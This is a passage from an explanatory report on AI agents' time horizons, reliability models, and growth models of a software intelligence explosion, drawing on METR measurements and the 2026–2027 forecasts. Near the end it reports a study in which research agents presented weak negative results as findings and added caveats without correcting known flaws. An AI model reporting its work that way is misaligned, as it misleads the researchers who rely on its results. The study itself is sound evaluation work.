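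| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. With a larger set of 228 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Tadepalli uses the trend as an input to a growth model of AI research.

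The measurements have become less certain as horizons have grown. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

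Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

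### Horizons on real research tasks

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of little more than two hours.

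*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's measurements badly exaggerate what agents can do. It estimates the horizon for 80% success at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while projections based on METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from how METR counts time. The people it timed were new to each task, and someone who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. A job that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could count as one hour at OpenAI. The remaining gap is large, and the untidiness of real work is a plausible reason.

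Agents have improved quickly on the real tasks too. In March they completed 23% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at that level of success therefore more than doubled in seven months. According to the critical article, growth at 80% success has been much slower than the projections.

### The half-life model

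Much useful work has to succeed far more than half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simple way to estimate horizons for higher success rates. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human, no matter how much it has already completed. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

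Let H be the 50% horizon. The chance of success at a task of length t is 2^(−t/H), so the horizon for a success probability p is

H × ln p / ln 0.5.

For 90% success this gives 0.152H, about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and for 99% it gives 0.0145H, about a seventieth. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could do tasks of just under two hours with 90% reliability and ten-minute tasks with 99%.

The model fits METR's data from early 2025 about as well overall as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. The measured figure was 25%, which is within the margin of error.

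People's success rate declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed 25% at three hours, 6% at six hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% as the prediction for 12 hours, which is the figure for six.) The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. However, a mix of strong and weak workers would produce the same pattern, because the strong ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

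In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/H)^k). If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is lower, the failure rate declines as the task goes on. The analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
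| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success at 2 times the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 8 times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 90% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/7 | 1/23 | 1/163 |
| 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

Agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this for long tasks. Given a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, the model predicts 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reported 35%.

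The bottom row shows that the new curve can't be right at the extremes. The curve implies that people with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives AI agents 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the new curve does. Ord therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

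### Whether agents get more reliable as they go

If failure rates declined during a task, an agent that had survived the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that curves of success against task length can't establish such a decline. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the others. Its overall success rate is 75% at ten minutes, 47% at 100 and 44% at 200. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the curve flattens because nearly all the longer tasks the agent completes are ones on which it has the longer half-life.

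Repeated attempts are more informative about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours without a failure. If the rate declines as the task goes on, succeeding twice at the short task is less likely, because the agent has to get through the risky first hour twice.

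Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose failure rate clearly declined. For the most capable models, succeeding at two tasks of equal length was typically as likely as succeeding at one task only 1.3 or 1.4 times as long as each, which suggests that the failure rate rises. But the same pattern would appear if tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for AI. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A better experiment would give agents the same task at several lengths.

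### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues gave language models simple tasks of increasing length. They supplied the knowledge and the complete plan, so the models only had to carry it out, like a cashier who has every price and keeps a running total. The models still failed when the tasks became long enough. Sinha and colleagues conclude that many failures on long tasks are mistakes in execution, so they don't show that the model can't reason.

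A model was more likely to make a mistake when its context window contained its own earlier mistakes. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and the length of the text did not fully explain it. The effect probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a text full of errors makes further errors more likely.

Making the models larger did not reduce self-conditioning, but letting them reason before answering did. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Qwen3's accuracy stayed fairly stable through 100 turns when the model reasoned first. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single answer.

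Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of completing a task that one error ruins, because it begins only after the first error. It matters when an agent can still correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of steps wrong until its first mistake and 1% afterwards. In 1,000 steps it makes an average of 4.3 mistakes, compared with one if its error rate had stayed at 0.1%, and it may have to find all of them.

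### A million moves without a mistake

An agent that never sees earlier mistakes can't repeat them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) gave each step of a long task to an agent that did only that step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 1,048,575 for 20. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

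For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If k is 3 and the first three answers agree, the move is settled. If the third answer disagrees with the first two, the leading answer needs at least two more votes. Before it counts the votes, MAKER also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The wrong answer then wins with probability

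1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

This is the same calculation as for two gamblers who play until one is k games ahead. The table shows the results if each answer is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead k | Wrong moves | Chance of solving 20 disks | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost zero | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost zero | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.2 million |
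| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer and takes only about one more answer per move. In general, a move takes about k/(2p − 1) answers, so less accurate models need many more. A model that is right 60% of the time would need a lead of 46 votes and about 230 answers per move to be as reliable as the last row. If a model is wrong more than half the time, and always in the same way, voting makes it worse.

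High average accuracy is not enough to get a million moves right. Like von Neumann's majority votes, this method can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, and one such mistake would ruin the solution.

A short program can solve the same puzzle perfectly in about a second, so MAKER's result is evidence of reliability rather than great ability. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps. A known rule determines every move, and the agent needs only that rule and a brief description of the current state. Each move has a single right answer, so a program can count the votes.

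*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses a mathematical theory to recommend small steps with a check on each, and finds that MAKER has this structure. But the theory doesn't apply to agents that debate one another, because a message in a debate can be persuasive and wrong.

### How much of AI research agents can divide and check

A typical long task, as METR uses the term, is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them all in an hour.

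AI research includes both kinds of work. A laboratory can easily divide up the testing of 200 settings for a training method. Finding out why a training run collapsed is much harder to divide, because each test depends on the result of the last one. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing the software that runs finished models. These figures show that a single time horizon can't describe all of AI research, though they don't measure how well each kind of work divides.

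A reliable automatic check can work where voting would fail, because the right answer has to appear only once rather than be the most common one.

Frequent checks also let an agent save its progress. Suppose it makes an error once in 1,000 steps and the task has 10,000 steps. If the only check comes at the end, the agent needs about 22,000 complete attempts, or 220 million steps. With a check after every 100 steps, it can save each correct stretch and repeat only the failed ones, so it needs about 11,000 steps. Exact storage is an advantage here because the agent can return to its last saved version without losing anything.

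These calculations assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that an agent gets 10% of its pieces of work wrong, and that a test misses one faulty piece in 100. About 0.1% of the pieces that pass will be wrong, so a set of 1,000 passing pieces will be free of errors only a third of the time. A proof checker such as Lean is close to perfect, so an agent can build on 1,000 verified results about as safely as on one. This holds even if nobody could have predicted how the proof would divide into steps.

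Tests for ordinary software are less dependable, since code can pass all of them and still be unusable. In follow-up research, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

Researchers cannot quickly check some of their most important decisions. In METR's November update, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the progress in programming and mathematics, but it needs a clear measure of success, which makes it hard to apply to such tasks. Choosing a research direction presents a similar problem, because researchers may not find out for months whether they chose well.

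However, a bad idea wastes only one experiment, while an unnoticed bug that makes a bad idea look good can undermine every later experiment that builds on that idea. Agents can therefore make progress even if most of their ideas fail, provided they are very reliable at finding out which ones work. Much of AI research makes this easier because an experiment often ends with a number, such as a score for how well a new model predicts text it has not seen.

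The same applies when one AI system designs the next. Developers can test the new system before they rely on it and keep an exact copy of the old one, so a failed design wastes time and computing power but doesn't undo earlier progress. Such errors would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. A flaw that the tests don't cover is more serious, because the new system could pass it on to the systems it designs.

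## What growth models require for an explosion

Unreliable agents would slow an intelligence explosion, but whether one can happen at all depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Economists and AI researchers study this with growth models, which can account for each difference between people and machines.

### When growth blows up

Let A be the level of AI on some scale. The simplest model is

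dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly the level of AI affects its own growth. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

If A starts at 1, k is 1 per year and r is 1.1, then A^(−0.1) starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year. It reaches 0 after ten years, when A becomes infinite.

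| Years | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

After one year the three results are almost the same, so it would be very hard to tell from early data which path AI is on. Doubling k would bring the blow-up forward from ten years to five, but it would not change the kind of growth.

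Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to really become infinite. The model can still describe a long stretch of progress before it reaches some limit, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run out of food.

The value of r depends on how research works. Ord derives it from a standard economic model of research.

1. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work it does per unit of computing power. With L researchers, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β). Here δ is the productivity of one researcher, λ is the duplication penalty, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.
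2. If the researchers are people and their number is fixed, A has an exponent of 1 − β. This is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.
3. If AI does the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA.
4. Substituting CA for L gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
5. With C fixed, this is the simple model with r = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore explodes only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the percentage growth rate by about 7%, because the extra labour slightly outweighs the extra difficulty. Estimates for the whole economy, such as a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, are far from meeting this condition. However, AI software has improved far faster than the economy has.

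Ord notes that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, in which the AI researchers get cheaper to run and therefore more numerous, but no smarter. If they could also make themselves smarter, progress would presumably be faster than the model predicts.

### How long each generation takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. The time this takes is the generation time.

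The difference is large when r is 2. If A starts at 1 and k = 1, A reaches infinity after one year in the continuous model. If the gains arrive only at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite after any number of years.

Ord proved that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

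1. If the generation times have no finite total, only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date.
2. If the gains have a finite total, A can't rise above a fixed level, however many generations there are.
3. If both conditions hold, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and their gains carry A past every level.

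The generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Generations lasting 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, and so on, take two years in total. Generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but the first million take about 14 years, and the total grows without limit. Gains of constant size therefore produce a blow-up in the first case, but even enormous gains don't in the second.

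Ord thinks some minimum generation time is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but an agent that keeps doing only this will soon run out of improvements. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. If each generation takes at least a month, there can be at most 120 generations in ten years.

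Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would accelerate while automation shortens each generation, continue at a fast but steady percentage rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This could still be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster and research then stayed at that speed, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

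### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

In Ord's equation, enough poor researchers can always replace a good one, because only the total amount of labour counts. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do at all. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help with those tasks. The tasks also depend on one another, so work on one only partly makes up for neglect of another. In this model, a software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency (output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can do) and capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) to improve fast enough.

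Without capability gains, people become the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can replace one another, even unlimited computing power raises research output to only about six times what people produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks. If AI can do 90%, the limit is about 370 times. Without efficiency gains, a fixed number of AI researchers are spread over more and more tasks. If they can do as much work as 100 people and the company has 100 human researchers, total output can't exceed that of 200 people.

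Tadepalli estimates a return for each condition, which must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. Ord's condition that λ > β is equivalent to λ/β > 1, and Tadepalli's efficiency return is this ratio adjusted for the scale on which A is measured.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
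| Both | | | 49% |

The efficiency return is the growth rate of AI efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and growth in research staff at 0.86, both on a logarithmic scale. The capability return comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from more computing power, which stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion.

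The 49% is the share of 200,000 simulations in which both returns were above 1, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, most of all the rate of efficiency progress. The four estimates of that rate run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. At 0.09 the efficiency return would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion, and at 1.17 it would be about 1.4. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

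The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be a serious bottleneck. It may be too pessimistic in another respect, because AI that chose research directions better than any person would count in the model only as more efficient at that task.

### Where the differences between people and machines come in

Neither Ord nor Tadepalli uses these models to compare human and machine memory or reliability, so the following assignments are inferences from their equations.

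| Difference | What it affects in the models | What it could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyability | The link between better software and more labour (L = CA) | Whether growth accelerates |
| Shared errors among copies | The duplication penalty λ | Whether growth accelerates |
| Consistency | How soon AI can do long tasks reliably | When AI takes over the research |
| Learning only through retraining | The minimum generation time | How fast growth can become |
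| Exact retention | How much of A is lost each year | The pace, slightly |
| Determinism | The overall pace k | The pace, slightly |

Copyability greatly helps an explosion but isn't strictly necessary. It lets a company turn a software improvement into more researchers, and without that link r would stay at 1 − β. However, a single machine that nobody could copy might still get more labour from the improvement by thinking faster, with no risk of duplicating a colleague's work. It might also become a better designer, which is all that Good's argument requires.

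The copies' shared errors work against this. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, r is 1.1 and growth is explosive. If the copies have the same ideas often enough to lower λ to 0.4, r is 0.9 and there is no explosion. With k unchanged, A after nine years would be 613 instead of ten billion. Duplication lowers λ only if the share of work it wastes rises with the number of copies. If half of all work is wasted whether there are ten copies or 10,000, progress is slower but λ stays the same.

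How far copying can go is disputed. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the possibility of an explosion. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them imagined duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. Copies of Ava would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replied that a few Avas would help, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all of her blind spots. Both could be right, since λ may be close to 1 for the first few copies and much lower for the ten-thousandth.

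Consistency mainly affects timing. In the half-life model, an agent's time horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of its horizon for 50% success. Reaching a given horizon at 99% instead of 50% therefore takes about six more doublings, or two to three and a half years at four to seven months each. If the ratio between the two horizons is constant, they grow at the same rate, and Tadepalli's capability condition doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues found the same doubling time for 50% and 80% success, which fits a constant ratio.

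The ratio may not stay constant. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It put the 90% horizon at only hours or days, whereas the half-life model implies months or more. If reliable horizons keep falling further behind, the capability return is lower than Tadepalli estimates. At the main estimate, though, the condition still holds as long as the reliable horizon doubles at least every 15 months.

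Retraining limits how short a generation can be. Suppose a new system takes nine months of research and three months of training. If AI reduces the research time to almost nothing, the generation time falls from 12 months to about three, and adding researchers can't reduce it further unless they shorten training. AI may find ways to do that, but probably not without limit. If the gain per generation stays the same, progress could be about four times as fast. Systems that learned continually from their work could pass on some improvements without waiting for the next training run. The lack of human-like learning is therefore more likely to limit the speed of an explosion than to prevent one.

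Exact retention and determinism make less difference. In the example with r = 1.1, if researchers each year forgot 5% of everything they had achieved, the blow-up would come after about ten years and three months instead of ten years. Human researchers keep written records, so their losses should be smaller. Determinism raises k a little because it makes debugging faster.

### Thorstad's objections

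The philosopher David Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is improbable. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he concedes that machines are better than people at maintaining large amounts of knowledge. Research becomes less productive partly because people spend longer and longer learning what their predecessors discovered, and machines could largely avoid this. But Thorstad argues that ideas also get harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, a difficulty machines would face too.

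This is a good reason not to expect much from perfect memory alone. It doesn't rule out an explosion, because β already represents the growing difficulty. An explosion depends on whether extra labour can outweigh that difficulty, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests that it sometimes can. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while the research effort needed to keep this up rose 18-fold. Roughly 21 doublings of the transistor count therefore took about four doublings of effort, which implies a λ/β of about 5 in Ord's equation. If every doubling of the transistor count had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated. Research can therefore get much harder and still pass the test, although software may be different, and chip-making needs expensive factories as well as ideas.

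Thorstad also points out that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, much as Amdahl's law limits what parallel workers can achieve. Tadepalli's capability condition addresses this because it depends on how quickly the part that only people can do is shrinking. Neither growth model resolves the objection for experiments that need a fixed amount of computing power.

Energy, materials and the laws of physics will eventually limit progress too. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted past world population well and predicted an infinite population by 2026, whereas forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord agrees that something will stop the growth of AI. The disagreement is about how far AI can advance first, and the models do not help settle that. A software intelligence explosion would at least not be delayed by the need to build new factories.

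Another objection is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than its inputs. Computing power has grown exponentially, while computers' chess ratings have risen only linearly. Ord replies that this depends on the scale, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. But this doesn't show which scale is right for measuring the ability to design AI, so Thorstad can fairly ask defenders of an explosion to propose one.

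Thorstad's most general point is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a short period of rapid growth doesn't show that the growth will last. Ord's mathematics supports this, since whether growth blows up depends on its whole future course. If the monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, growth would be faster than exponential, but A might still never become infinite. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Ord's tenfold speed-up shows why a modest version could matter so much, and it needs neither infinite growth nor lasting acceleration.

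### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the effect of AI on AI research mostly from surveys and companies' own statements. In August, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, was still using very different estimates of how much AI sped up programming. A METR experiment had found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of four times.

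METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, published on November 5. In October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On an index that combines many test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

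METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that about 80% of it came from using AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

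The result surprised some experts more than others. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later one of about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

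The evidence has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the improvement in general ability. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, arguing that it could help other developers speed up. METR saw nothing that would stop progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion.

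Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right, a company with 12 times as much labour would progress only 3.5 times as fast with a λ of 0.5, and less if experiments had to wait for computing power. At the same λ, a speed-up of 1.7 times would take almost three times as much labour.

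None of this shows that a software intelligence explosion has begun. The growth models describe what would happen if computing power stopped growing, but Anthropic's kept growing during the period. An explosion in the models also depends on whether each further improvement will speed up progress again, and METR measured only how much faster progress had already become.

### The forecasts for 2027

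METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028. Before the report, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

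Several of their methods simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

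The agreement is less impressive than it looks because much of the evidence comes from one company over about a year. The simple extrapolations also leave out any further speedup from automation, so they would underestimate progress if the feedback loop is strong.

The group's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that an update at the end of December 2025 had put superintelligence in 2034. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were a weak basis for such dates, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, and people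 disagree about whether the trend will steepen.

Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, but changes this large suggest that the dates are very uncertain. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi agrees that AI could take over AI research in 2027 but puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

### What agents still did badly

Speeding up research as an assistant is different from conducting it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could answer a research question on their own. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

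The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

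More time or money would probably not have helped, since both agents spent less than half their budget. They repeatedly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. Better memory alone would not have fixed this, because the agents knew about these errors and still failed to correct them. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

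The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. Developers have released stronger models since. Still, its results are compatible with METR's. Agents that can program and run experiments may greatly speed up a company's research while people choose the questions and decide when to start again.

In Tadepalli's model, those decisions are among the tasks that only people can do, and the capability return of 3.45 depends on the assumption that AI will steadily take them over as its time horizons grow. That is plausible if the decisions are hard for AI mainly because projects are long, but the agents made their worst decisions on the first day. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks, people will remain a bottleneck for longer than the time horizons suggest.
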